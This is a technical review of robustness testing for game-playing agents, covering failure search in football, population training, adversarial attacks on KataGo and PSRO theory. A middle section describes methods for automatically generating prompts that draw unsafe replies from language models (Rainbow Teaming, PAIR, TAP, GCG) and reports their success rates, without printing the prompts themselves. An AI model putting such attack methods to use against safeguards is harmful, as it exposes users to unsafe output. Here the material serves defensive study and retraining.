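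Samvelyan and colleagues then examined the highest-scoring positions and described 11 kinds of failure. TiZero often passed to teammates who were clearly offside, which gave the other team a free kick. In some positions, its players shot into their own goal without being forced to. Its players always sprinted, and three defenders failed to stop an attacker who walked past them, because they tried to block him instead of tackling. Players also shot from narrow angles, hesitated in front of goal or ran back and forth for no reason.

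TiZero had the information to avoid the offside passes, because its inputs include flags for teammates who may be offside. Lin and colleagues also show its defenders moving up the pitch together to catch an opponent offside. TiZero had therefore learned to use the rule in some situations but not others.

### How much the grid and luck contributed

From random starting positions, TiZero's mean regret was slightly below zero, so on average it did slightly better than the reference policies. But this average includes every position sampled, while MADRID's includes only the highest-regret position found for each cell.

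A second baseline also generated every position from scratch but kept the best one in each cell. It did nearly as well as MADRID at first but fell behind later. Much of MADRID's advantage over random sampling therefore comes from keeping the best positions, and altering stored positions adds to that advantage later in the search.

Neither baseline tests whether the grid helped, which would require a search that also alters its best positions but ignores where the ball is. The grid made MADRID search the whole pitch, and it found failures everywhere, with the largest mostly near the goal that the reference policy was attacking. But ball position does not determine whether a teammate is offside, which way a player will shoot or how fast an attacker runs. The search found these failures because they raised the regret score. If an offside pass and an own goal fell in the same cell, the archive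 would keep only the one with the higher score for each reference policy.

Keeping the highest of many noisy regret estimates also overstates the true regret. Suppose the reference policy and TiZero would each score in half their games from a certain position, with no goals in the other games, so the true regret is zero. With four games each, the estimated regret is still 0.5 or more about 14% of the time. MAP-Elites keeps the highest estimate in each cell, so if the search tries 30 such positions in one cell, there is a 99% chance that the estimate it keeps is at least 0.5.

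*Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) warns that archives can end up containing mostly mediocre solutions that had lucky evaluations. The usual check, described in *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022), is to run every stored solution many more times after the search and report the corrected scores.

Samvelyan and colleagues do not report such a check, and neither does Samvelyan's 2024 thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, which covers the same experiment. The figures of 90% and 70% may therefore be too high. But luck is unlikely to explain MADRID's lead over the second baseline, because that baseline also kept its highest noisy scores. The recorded games show clear mistakes too, even if their exact frequency is uncertain.

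### Could an opponent bring these positions about?

MADRID places all the players directly, including TiZero's own. A real opponent controls only its own team and has to reach the position from a kick-off while TiZero controls the other. TiZero also has a memory of earlier play, which is presumably blank when a game starts in the middle of an attack.

How much a bad position matters depends on how often it arises. Suppose positions with a regret of 1 came up in one match in 10,000. An opponent that played exactly like TiZero until such a position arose, then switched to the reference policy, would gain only 0.0001 goals per match. These positions would be a serious weakness only if an opponent could steer play towards them.

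Some of the failures look easier to exploit than others. Any attacker can choose to walk with the ball, so the defenders' trouble with slow opponents could well appear in ordinary matches. An own goal that requires an unusual arrangement of both teams might never occur. Samvelyan and colleagues did not train an opponent to create any of these situations, so the experiment does not measure how exploitable TiZero is over a full match.

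They also left retraining TiZero on these positions to future work, so it is unknown whether this would correct the underlying mistakes or only TiZero's play in the archived positions.

### Searches that include the missing comparison

Two later studies compare a search that rewards variety with one that looks only for failures. In *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025), Bartlett, Liem and Panichella tested agents that drive a car, park a car and make a humanoid walk. Rewarding variety as well as failure uncovered up to 83% more distinct failures in the driving agent and up to 40% more in the parking agent. Counting distinct failures favors a search that rewards variety, but a tester who wants to know all the ways an agent can fail would also want to find as many distinct failures as possible.

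In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) went on to retrain their targets, models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Their method, Q-DEG, varies 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera, the lighting and the colours. If a change would make the instruction no longer match the scene, for example by moving a bowl away from the plate it should be next to, the method corrects the positions.

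Q-DEG takes its descriptor from the robot model itself. It records the activity in the model's last hidden layer at the start of each attempt and compresses it to two numbers, which determine the scene's cell in a 100 by 100 archive. Two scenes therefore count as different if the model's initial activity differs between them. This descriptor suits the target model better than a feature chosen by hand, but it may not reflect failures that develop only later in the task.

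The model attempts each scene four times, and the scene's score is the share of attempts that fail. A scene where all four fail scores zero, because the model needs at least one success to imitate during retraining. Q-DEG then retrains the model on its shortest successful attempt in each difficult scene, mixed with some of the model's original training data.

In simulation, the retrained models handled unfamiliar difficult scenes better than the original models. They also did better than models retrained on scenes from random sampling or from a search that only maximised failure. The comparison with failure-only search, which MADRID lacks, suggests that variety among the failures helped training. But the scenes do not react to the robot, so a model that copes with them could still lose to an opponent that adapts.

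### Test prompts for language models

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) uses MAP-Elites to write prompts that lead a language model to give unsafe replies, so that developers can correct these failures. In the main safety experiment, the archive has 100 cells, one for each combination of ten harm categories and ten request styles.

The search chooses a cell, favouring those with weak prompts, and a language model rewrites a stored prompt to fit that cell. The target model answers the new prompt. Another language model then compares this reply with the reply to the prompt already in the cell, and the search keeps the prompt that drew the less safe reply. A direct comparison can still show which prompt is better when both would get the maximum numerical score.

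According to Samvelyan, the search worked better when it adapted prompts from one cell to another than when it wrote each prompt from scratch or altered prompts only within their own cells. After 2,000 rounds against Llama 2-chat 7B, a small model from Meta, about 92% of the prompts in the archive produced unsafe replies.

One test shows how a full archive can contain little variety. The search normally rejects a new prompt whose wording is too close to its parent's. Removing this filter raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but the search then reused effective prompts in many cells. The cell labels were as varied as before, but the similarity between prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 means that they share all their wording.

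Samvelyan then ran the search 15 times to collect 1,500 prompts. He used the prompts from 12 runs to train the model to refuse and kept those from the other three for testing. The table shows how often different tests produced unsafe replies.

| Test | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the three held-out runs, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| The same prompts, judged by a safety classifier | 95% | 0.7% |
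| A different automated attack method | 14% | 0% |
| A new search against the current model | 92% | 39% |

Retraining gave partial protection. When the same method searched again, it found prompts that worked against the retrained model in about two-fifths of the cells. The almost complete success in the first two rows was against prompts from searches on the old model, so a test on held-out prompts alone would have greatly overstated the protection. Samvelyan expects further rounds of search and retraining to help more, but did not test this.

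The training did little harm to the model's general abilities. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 22.4% to 21.9%, and its helpfulness score also fell slightly.

Even the new search covers only categories of prompt that its designers fixed in advance, and the size of the grid limits how many prompts it can store. *Rainbow Teaming* acknowledges both limits. The drop in another method's success rate from 14% to 0% is some evidence of wider protection, but that method had rarely succeeded to begin with.

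### Starting games from stored states

MADRID and Q-DEG search for difficult situations and place the agent in them. A simpler way to widen state coverage is to start some training games from saved states, as Gessler and colleagues did in Overcooked. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) did this with Go-Exploit, a version of AlphaZero that picks its starting positions from an archive of states it has seen. Unlike MADRID's positions, these states arise through legal moves from the start of the game.

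Once an agent is strong, it matters which positions its training games start from. Go-Exploit chooses among stored positions with equal probability. This brought no gain when Tsai and colleagues tried it on their strong 9×9 Go agent, but the agent did improve when training favoured positions it had misjudged. They suggest that a strong agent has already mastered most of its stored positions, so choosing among them at random wastes most of the games.

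Tsai and colleagues also call their score regret, but it measures how far the agent's evaluations were from the final result:

$$\mathcal{R}(s_t)=\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t}^{T}\big(V(s_i)-z\big)^2$$

Here $V(s_i)$ is the agent's evaluation of the move it chose in state $s_i$, *z* is the result, and *T* is the last step of the game. The score requires no reference policies. But if an agent correctly predicts a loss, its regret is low even when a better player could have avoided it.

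The method also partly corrects for lucky scores. Each time a game starts from a stored position, the method replaces the position's score with the average of the old score and the latest measurement. If a position is stored with a score of 0.8 and the next two measurements are zero, its score falls to 0.4 and then 0.2, so training soon uses it less.

In 9×9 Go, the average regret of stored positions fell from 0.655 when they entered the store to 0.296 when they left. Tsai and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent corrected its mistakes. Part of the fall is probably regression to the mean, because positions enter the store when their scores are unusually high.

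Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, because they measured exploitability exactly. They used Kuhn poker, a three-card poker game, and Goofspiel with four cards per player. To make good play hard to discover, they replaced each decision with a walk across a grid. A player who wants to play a certain card must reach its square in 10 or 20 steps, with no wasted moves. A player who misses the square forfeits the game, which carries a larger penalty than any ordinary loss.

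A program that walked perfectly but chose its cards at random played 1,000 games to supply the stored states. Self-play then started either none, half, or all of its games from these states, and the rest from the beginning.

Without the walks, all three versions reached similarly low exploitability. With 10-step walks, ordinary self-play in Goofspiel stalled at an exploitability of about 4 to 6, while both versions with stored starts did much better. With 20-step walks, ordinary self-play learned almost nothing in Goofspiel and stayed at about 6. The versions with stored starts kept improving in both games, though nothing rewarded them for variety.

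Training from stored starts can also produce the wrong strategy when players have hidden information. Lanier and colleagues show this with a game in which the first player picks A or B, and the second player then does the same without seeing the first choice. The table gives the first player's payoff.

| First player's choice | Second player picks A | Second player picks B |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 |
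| B | 1 | −10 |

At equilibrium, each player picks A with probability 11/13, and the first player loses 9/13 of a point on average. Suppose that training starts just after the first choice, using stored games in which that choice was random. The second player then faces A and B equally often, whatever the first player has learned to do. The first player averages 0 if the second player picks A and −4.5 if it picks B, so the second player learns to always pick B. In a real game, the first player can then win a point every time by always picking A.

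The remedy is to tell both players whether the game began normally or from a stored state. The policy can then learn different behaviour for the two cases while sharing skills such as how to reach a square. Lanier and colleagues prove that the part of an equilibrium policy used in normal games is an equilibrium of the original game. When half the games began from stored states and players received this signal, exploitability was low even with 20-step walks. When every game began from a stored state, exploitability stayed above 0.7 even without walks. This bias was small in Kuhn poker and Goofspiel.

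These results are strong evidence that better state coverage can reduce exploitability, but only in small games where random card choices reach every important decision. For larger games, Lanier and colleagues propose using records of skilled human play, which they assume cover the strategies that matter at equilibrium. Cui and Du's theorem implies that such records could still omit situations that an opponent can force with moves no skilled player would make. For example, records of good blocking would probably not include a robot that wins by lying on the ground.

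## Does training against a population protect an agent from attackers it has never met?

Lanier and colleagues could calculate exploitability exactly because their games were tiny. In a larger game, the nearest equivalent is to freeze the agent after training and train a new opponent solely to beat it, as Gleave and colleagues did with their adversarial policies. Good results against the agent's training opponents are not enough, because it has had the chance to adapt to them.

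This test measures how much the attacker wins and how much training it needs before it gets ahead. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports the first measure for Solly, a program that learned the bidding and bluffing game Liar's Poker by self-play. New attackers gained about 1.0 unit per round against a version of Solly with 10,000 steps of training, but only about 0.25 against later versions. Self-play alone can therefore make an agent harder to exploit, and training against a population has to do better than that to justify the extra resources it needs.

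### Eighty opponents in Laser Tag

Czempin and Gleave used this test to compare population training with self-play. Their method trains one agent, the protagonist, against *n* opponents. It alternates between training the opponents against a frozen protagonist and training the protagonist against all the frozen opponents. The opponents share the same network design and goal, and differ only in their random initialisation.

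In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and try to hit each other with a beam of light. A hit gives the shooter a point and takes one from the other player. Obstacles block the beams, and players can see 17 squares ahead but only two behind. Czempin and Gleave trained five agents with each method for 25 million steps. They then trained three new opponents to attack each agent, for up to 50 million steps.

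Attackers got ahead of the self-play agents after fewer than 15 million training steps on average. Training agents against populations of 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents generally delayed this. Larger populations delayed it for longer, though the results were noisy and the benefit of adding opponents shrank. Attackers needed almost twice as much training to get ahead of agents trained against 80 opponents as they did to get ahead of self-play agents.

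The defence took much more computation than the attack. Each opponent trains for as many steps as the protagonist, so a population of 80 takes 81 times the computation of self-play, or about 2 billion steps instead of 25 million. Against this defence, the attacker has to train for perhaps 15 million more steps. Attackers that kept training still beat the protagonists on average.

Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra training is often tolerable. A company that limits how often outsiders can query its agent also limits how long they can train against it, and many attackers have few resources. The opponents in the population can also train in parallel.

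After about 20 million steps, attackers' average results against the self-play agents got worse, so by the end those agents were holding up better than the population-trained protagonists. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training an attacker is less stable against a self-play agent, and some of their self-play agents were hard to beat. But the decline offers little protection, because an attacker can stop training and keep its best version.

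### A message that should not matter

The second game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, one of which is the target. The defender knows which one and tries to stay close to it. The aggressor doesn't know, but scores more when it is near the target and the defender is far away, so it has to infer the target from the defender's movements.

At first, attackers could not do better than ordinary self-play opponents. Czempin and Gleave then let each player send the other a symbol at every step. The symbols did not affect movement or score, so the best policy was to ignore them. Attacks failed with fewer than 25 symbols to choose from and succeeded with 50 or more. With 50 symbols, an attacker in the defender role scored almost twice as much against the aggressor as the aggressor's self-play opponent had.

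Training against two opponents removed most of this weakness, and populations of 4, 8 and 16 gave about the same protection. Attackers needed at least as many training steps as the protagonist to outperform its training opponents. Even with twice as many steps, their advantage was small.

Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push has only a few broad strategies, and that slightly more variety may be enough to deal with the symbols. One possible reason is that an agent trained against a single opponent can come to rely on how that opponent sends symbols. Two opponents that start from different random networks probably send symbols differently, which would make the symbols less useful to the agent. In Laser Tag, strategies can vary in more ways, and even training against 80 opponents left the agent with weaknesses.

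These experiments test the effect of population size, not of a reward for novelty. Czempin and Gleave leave to future work whether fewer opponents would be enough if training made them as different as possible. The closest evidence comes from card games, where Yao and colleagues' policy-distance bonus reduced exploitability in Leduc poker but gave mixed results in 13-card Goofspiel.

### Adversaries borrowed from other training runs

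Training against a population does not have to multiply the amount of training. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) kept the total number of steps fixed and divided the games among the adversaries. Their agents controlled simulated robots, and each adversary could disturb a robot by adding up to a quarter of the maximum command to each motor.

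Vinitsky and colleagues explain the value of several adversaries with a robot that walks east in a side wind. If one adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and may fall when the wind stops or changes direction. With several adversaries, if the robot leans one way, another adversary can push it from the other side, so it has to learn to walk carefully. They relied on random initialisation to make the adversaries different and added no diversity bonus.

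Vinitsky and colleagues first tested each agent against adversaries from other training runs. Agents trained with one adversary did well against their own but very badly against the others, while agents trained with three did about equally well against both. This is an easier test than training a new attacker against each agent, because the borrowed adversaries had learned to disturb a different agent. The researchers acknowledge that the adversaries in the groups of three could also have been weaker.

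They therefore ran a second test with high or low friction on different combinations of body parts. The table shows average rewards. The last column is for an agent trained without an adversary but with random mass and friction in each game.

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random mass and friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
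| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Three adversaries did better than one on every robot, though only by 2% for Ant. Vinitsky and colleagues tried up to eleven with Hopper, and the reward peaked at three. They suspect that with more adversaries, each one got too little training, but they did not isolate the cause. Czempin and Gleave gave every opponent the full number of training steps partly to avoid this problem. They also suggest that small disturbances to a robot's motors allow fewer kinds of attack than a full two-player game does.

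The last column shows how much robustness can depend on the variation a designer chooses. Randomizing mass and friction worked best for Hopper and Ant but badly for Half-Cheetah, where the agent learned to do well at low friction by sacrificing performance in all other conditions. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the range of friction, the same method became the most robust for Half-Cheetah too.

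### Why new policies may stop appearing

A population can also stop growing because training no longer finds anything new to add. *NeuPL* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2022) trained a whole population inside one neural network, which takes a description of the opponents' mixture as input and plays the corresponding policy. The method works like PSRO, but it keeps improving the earlier policies and lets all the policies share skills. It starts training another policy only when the latest one receives some weight in the equilibrium.

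The main test was running-with-scissors, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players walk around collecting items. Each player sees only a small area ahead and has to guess what the other is collecting. At the end, the players compare their collections. The first three policies specialised in rock, paper and scissors, and a fourth learned to watch its opponent before choosing.

The number of distinct policies levelled off at 12 even when the network had room for more, and allowing more than eight policies made little difference to robustness. Liu, Marris and colleagues measured robustness by playing populations against each other, with each side choosing its best mixture. This test is stricter than an average win rate, but neither side can train a new policy after seeing the other.

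In a separate experiment, new agents trained against frozen mixtures of the population's policies. An agent starting from a random network learned to beat a mixture of the first two policies but failed against mixtures of the first four and the first seven, even after prolonged training. Agents that started with parts of the population's own network, which already represented the game and its strategies, learned to beat the same mixtures.

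A tester using only untrained attackers would therefore have thought those mixtures safe. The same problem affects the limit of 12. Liu, Marris and colleagues suggest that reliable exploiters became too hard to find after that point, so some may still have existed.

### Fighting games and language models

A more recent test found that training against populations gave almost no protection. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained new attackers against agents for the fighting game Street Fighter. The agents had been trained independently, with PSRO, or in a league, a population method like the one that produced AlphaStar. The table shows how often the attackers succeeded against agents playing on each side of the screen.

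| Training method | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 96% | 91% |
| League | 94% | 94% |
| PSRO | 97% | 88% |

The attackers trained until they stopped improving, so the results do not show whether the population methods delayed them, as in Laser Tag. The test also used only the highest-rated agent from each method. PSRO's guarantee applies to a mixture of policies, and a single policy from a safe mixture can be easy to beat. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing each move at random with equal probability is safe, but a player who always chooses rock loses to paper.

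Experiments on language models gave a more encouraging result, though with one attacker that kept learning instead of a population. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a model together with an attacker that wrote harmful requests for it, then tested the finished model against other attack methods. Two of these, PAIR and TAP, write readable prompts. PAIR's success rate fell from 45% against the original model to 7% against the retrained one, and TAP's fell from 49% to 10%.

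The success rate of a third method, GCG, which can produce unreadable strings, fell from 62% to 25%. Training had concentrated on readable prompts, so the protection was weaker against attacks less like those used in training. The drop is still substantial, and it was measured with attacks aimed at the retrained model rather than by replaying old prompts.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

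The hardest known case is Go, where new attackers have kept finding ways to beat KataGo despite its superhuman play. Tseng and colleagues tested the hand-written positions that KataGo's developer had added to training, and also ran nine rounds of their own defence. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker to beat the improved program.

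This resembles training against a growing population, because the program's training data still included games against all the earlier attackers. The final program beat the first eight attackers but lost to the ninth and to others trained separately. The table shows some of the attacks on the two kinds of defence. "Search" is roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move, and about 64 positions are enough for superhuman play.

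| Defence | Attack | Search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| More positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

The ninth attacker used 26% as much computation as the program it beat, and the separate attacker used less than 5%. The defences had some effect, because more search nearly stopped the separate attacker, whereas the original attack on the undefended program had quickly learned to overcome additional search.

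The gift attack was a new kind of attack. KataGo gives up two stones for no benefit, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The attacker can then revive a group of stones that had seemed lost. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its inputs mark the moves the rule forbids.

The nine attackers, however, all used rings. Each one started from its predecessor, and they differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. These differences barely seem important to people, who defend against all the versions in much the same way, but KataGo's defence against one version did not carry over to the next.

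More varied attackers might therefore help, or they might just give KataGo more separate cases to learn. Tseng and colleagues are fairly hopeful, because defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation, and they suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks. The obstacle is finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues also suggest trying PSRO, but did not test it.

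Some evidence suggests that the problem persists. In August 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026) reported that Ke Jie, a former opponent of AlphaGo, had said on a livestream that people can beat the strongest Go programs by deliberately playing badly. He traced the idea to weak programs trained to beat strong ones, and said it can work even when the human gives the program a nine-stone head start. His remarks fit what Tseng and colleagues found when a human expert copied several of their attacks, but they are not a controlled test of a particular version of KataGo.

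### Old opponents in Big 2

Older versions of an agent are the easiest population to collect, since training produces them anyway. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* compared training against these older versions with training against the current one. The stronger of its two learners won 43.5% of games against a rule-based player after ordinary self-play, and 40.6% after training against a pool of up to 20 saved versions. An average player would win 25%, since the game has four players.

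The proposed explanation is that old versions make mistakes the learner already knows how to punish, so it learns less from playing them. But the gap is small. Each figure comes from 1,000 games, so chance could easily produce a difference of three percentage points. Ordinary self-play did better in all six comparisons, which covered two learners and three kinds of test opponent, but each comparison used only one training run per method.

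The study measured win rates against fixed, rule-based players and did not train any attackers. A pool of old versions could lower an agent's average win rate and still make it harder to exploit. Training also lasted only about 320,000 games, and the study suggests that the pool might improve robustness over a longer run.

### Drivers that try to confuse their neighbours

*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a novelty reward. The paper trains simulated cars that all share one neural network. In each game, half the cars only try to reach their goals safely. The other half also earn a reward for making the three nearest cars less certain what to do.

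To measure a car's uncertainty, the method runs its network five times with different parts randomly switched off, and records how much the answers disagree. The reward depends on the change in uncertainty from one step to the next:

$$R_i=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\big(U_j(t)-U_j(t-1)\big)$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of three cars nearest to car $i$, and $U_j(t)$ is the uncertainty of car $j$ at step $t$. If the three neighbours' uncertainties change by 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, car $i$ earns 0.1. Driving up to a car that is already uncertain earns nothing unless that car becomes more uncertain.

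All the methods used Waymo traffic scenes for training. The table shows how often the cars reached their goals without a collision in unfamiliar Waymo scenes and in two other driving datasets.

| Training method | Waymo | nuPlan | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for raising uncertainty | 99.41% | 99.12% | 82.39% |
| Ordinary self-play | 99.29% | 97.97% | 78.03% |
| Reward for distinguishable behaviours | 98.36% | 97.16% | 75.00% |
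| Varied levels of randomness | 98.33% | 95.67% | 76.92% |

The two methods that encouraged variety without aiming it at the other cars' weaknesses did worse than ordinary self-play in every column. Uncertainty was a useful target because it predicted failure. Cars failed in 15% of the most uncertain tenth of cases and 1% of the least uncertain tenth.

Marvi and colleagues attribute the better transfer to a wider range of internal states. They reduced the activity of the network's memory to three numbers and divided the possible values into 8,000 cells. The network trained with the uncertainty reward visited 35.7% of the cells during testing, compared with 19.3% after ordinary self-play.

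A comparison of two methods cannot show that wider coverage caused the improvement, and Marvi and colleagues do not report coverage for the two less successful diversity methods. Coverage also depends on how each network represents a scene, so one network may fill more cells than another without having met more kinds of traffic.

The transfer tests also had no attackers. One car used the trained policy while the others replayed recorded journeys, without reacting to it or trying to make it crash. An attacker would look for the agent's worst mistakes, and some of those may come in situations where the agent is confident. During training, the uncertainty reward does not reward the other cars for finding such situations, however badly the agent handles them.

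## For the same computation, is it better to reward difference or to select for lower exploitability?

Huang, Lian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conflux-PSRO* that a diversity bonus pulls each new policy away from the highest score and fills the population with weak policies. As a result, they say, exploitability is hard to reduce until training has explored most of the possibilities.

In their example, a person on a small grid heads for a shelter one square at a time, chased by a monster that moves one or two squares in a straight line. The person must turn often because the monster gains ground on straight stretches. Suppose diversity-driven training has found two routes that turn often and a weaker third route. Each eventually runs straight for too long, and the monster catches the person. But the person escapes by starting on one of the better routes and switching to the other at the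 right moment.

Conflux-PSRO looks for such combinations. Every few iterations, it picks policies that have high weight in the table's equilibrium and behave differently from one another. It copies them and trains a router to choose which copy acts in each state, while the copies keep learning. It then trains a single policy to imitate the router and adds that policy to the population.

Huang and colleagues report that Conflux-PSRO had lower exploitability than ordinary PSRO, rectified PSRO, Pipeline PSRO and PSD-PSRO in Leduc poker and five-card Goofspiel. It also had lower exploitability in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, where they estimated exploitability by training an opponent. In another test, each method added one policy to a population from PSD-PSRO. In Goofspiel, where the maximum score is 1, the Conflux-PSRO policy scored about 0.2 more on average against the existing meta-strategy.

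However, Conflux-PSRO has its own diversity bonus and did considerably worse when that bonus was removed. Its combination rounds also train an opponent, a router and a final policy, so they use more games than one ordinary best response. The experiments set the number of games for each best response, not for the whole run, so they do not show which method is better for the same computation.

### A strong reply can be a poor addition

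A policy that scores higher against the current meta-strategy does not necessarily make the population much less exploitable. *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier et al., 2024) gives an example with three policies. B beats A by 1, C beats B by 2, and A ties with C. A population of A alone has an exploitability of 1, because B earns 1 against it, so PSRO adds B. The equilibrium of the game restricted to A and B is pure B. C earns 2 against B, so the meta-strategy is now twice as exploitable.

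*Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces Anytime PSRO, which instead trains against the least exploitable mixture. Here that mixture is two-thirds A and one-third B, and B and C both earn 2/3 against it. The algorithm finds it by repeatedly adjusting the weights. If A has less than two-thirds of the weight, the best reply is C, which beats B but only ties with A, so the algorithm moves weight to A. If A has more than two-thirds, the best reply is B, and the algorithm moves weight back to B.

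In a large game, Anytime PSRO cannot compute an exact reply every time it changes the weights, so it keeps training one attacker as the weights change. This takes no more games than PSRO. With exact replies, exploitability can rise between iterations only by a small approximation error. This limit is not guaranteed with a trained attacker, and in Goofspiel the exploitability of Anytime PSRO varied widely between iterations.

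Even a best reply to the safest mixture may be a poor policy to add. If the population contains only rock, adding paper lowers population exploitability from 1 to 1/3. Adding a single policy that chooses equally among rock, paper and scissors lowers it to 0, although its expected payoff against rock is 0. McAleer and colleagues point out that diversity methods share this problem, because most of them add policies that never randomise.

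Their remedy, Self-Play PSRO, also adds a randomising policy in each round, which it makes by training a policy against the opponent's current attacker and averaging the successive versions. In Leduc poker, a small Battleship game and repeated rock-paper-scissors, the method lowered exploitability much faster than PSRO or Anytime PSRO in the early iterations. It used the same number of games but more computation, and it tended to level off at a higher exploitability than Anytime PSRO.

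### What the table of results cannot reveal

Zhang and colleagues prove that PSRO has a more general weakness, even when every best response is exact. For any rule that computes the meta-strategy from the table of results alone, and any number *N*, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with *N* policies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every policy first.

A simple game shows how this happens when the rule is the equilibrium of the table. The game has policies numbered from 1 to 100, and each one beats all those below it. Policies 2 to 99 win by 1 against the policy just below them and by 0.6 against all other lower policies. Policy 100 wins by 0.9 against every other policy, so always playing it is the equilibrium.

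PSRO starts with policy 1 and adds policy 2. The table's equilibrium then puts all its weight on policy 2. Policy 3 scores 1 against policy 2, while policy 100 scores only 0.9, so PSRO adds policy 3. It keeps adding the next policy in order until it has all 100. Population exploitability drops to 0.9 when PSRO adds policy 2, stays there through the next 97 additions, and falls to 0 only when PSRO adds policy 100.

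The proof constructs such a trap for any rule by working out which mixtures the rule will produce and setting the payoffs accordingly. Each new policy beats all earlier ones and is a best response to the current mixture, but not to any earlier mixture. The rule cannot avoid the trap because the payoffs in the table do not depend on the policies outside the table.

A mixture that leads out of the trap may still exist. In the example, policy 100 is the best response to an equal mixture of policies 1 and 2, scoring 0.9 while policy 3 scores 0.8. Zhang and colleagues show that for some of these games, a rule designed for the specific game reaches an equilibrium in *S* + 2 iterations, where *S* is the number of policies the equilibrium uses. Such a rule can't be used in practice because it needs payoffs for policies that nobody has found yet.

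The theorem is about the choice of mixture and does not directly cover diversity bonuses, which change the response. But a bonus would not necessarily help. In the example, every policy outside the population is equally new by PSD-PSRO's measure, so they all get the same bonus and the next policy in line again scores highest.

### Generating several candidates and keeping one

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, Global PSRO, tries several mixtures and checks what each resulting policy would do for the population:

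1. Form 16 mixtures of the current population. One is the equilibrium of the table, and the other 15 are random.
2. Train a reply to each mixture. A single neural network takes the mixture as input and learns all 16 replies.
3. For each reply, estimate what population exploitability would be after adding it. This uses the method from Anytime PSRO, with one network acting as the attacker for all 16 cases.
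4. Add the reply with the lowest estimate, along with the attacker trained against the safest mixture of the enlarged population.

In the game with 100 policies, suppose the population contains policies 1 and 2. Policy 100 is the best response whenever policy 2 has between 10% and 75% of the weight, which is true of 65% of random mixtures, so it will almost certainly be among the 16 candidates. Adding it lowers population exploitability to 0, while adding policy 3 leaves it at 0.9, so selection picks policy 100.

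For some of the games that trap ordinary PSRO, Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected number of additions is at most

$$2+\frac{2S}{1-(1-c)^{K-1}}$$

if this is less than the number needed to add everything. Here *K* is the number of mixtures, and *c* is a lower bound on the chance that a random mixture has a given missing equilibrium policy as its best response. With 16 mixtures and an equilibrium of one policy, the bound is about 4.5 when *c* is 0.1. When *c* is 0.001, it is about 136, which is no help in a game with 100 policies. The method therefore depends on random mixtures of known policies being fairly likely to provoke the missing ones.

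An attacker that has trained too little can also make a useless candidate look good. Global PSRO corrects for this with the score

$$\widehat{\mathcal{PE}}_k+(1-p_k)\big(\widehat{\mathcal{PE}}_{\text{old}}-U_k\big)$$

where $\widehat{\mathcal{PE}}_k$ is the estimate for candidate *k*, $p_k$ is the candidate's weight in the safest mixture, and $\widehat{\mathcal{PE}}_{\text{old}}$ is the estimate before any addition. $U_k$ is what the candidate's attacker earns against the old population's safest mixture. If the candidate has almost no weight, the mixture has hardly changed, and a competent attacker should still do well against the old one.

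Suppose the old estimate is 0.30. Two candidates each have an estimate of 0.15, and each one's attacker earns only 0.18 against the old mixture. A candidate with 10% of the weight scores 0.258, and one with 80% scores 0.174.

### Results in 13-card Goofspiel

Zhang and colleagues gave every method the same number of game steps, including those used to evaluate candidates. In 13-card Goofspiel, they compared PSRO with and without the PSD bonus under four rules for the meta-strategy. Among these, *PRD* gradually shifts weight towards higher-scoring policies, *AlphaRank* favours policies that come up often when players repeatedly switch to better replies, and *uniform* weights all policies equally.

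The table shows estimated population exploitability, averaged over four runs. The figure after each ± is the spread between runs, which Zhang and colleagues call the variance.

| Rule | PSRO, 19.2 million steps | PSD-PSRO, 19.2 million steps | PSRO, 153.6 million steps | PSD-PSRO, 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.579 ± 0.086 | 0.670 ± 0.007 | 0.193 ± 0.044 | 0.211 ± 0.028 |
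| PRD | 0.667 ± 0.046 | 0.739 ± 0.054 | 0.366 ± 0.013 | 0.309 ± 0.001 |
| AlphaRank | 0.459 ± 0.060 | 0.599 ± 0.010 | 0.178 ± 0.054 | 0.160 ± 0.006 |
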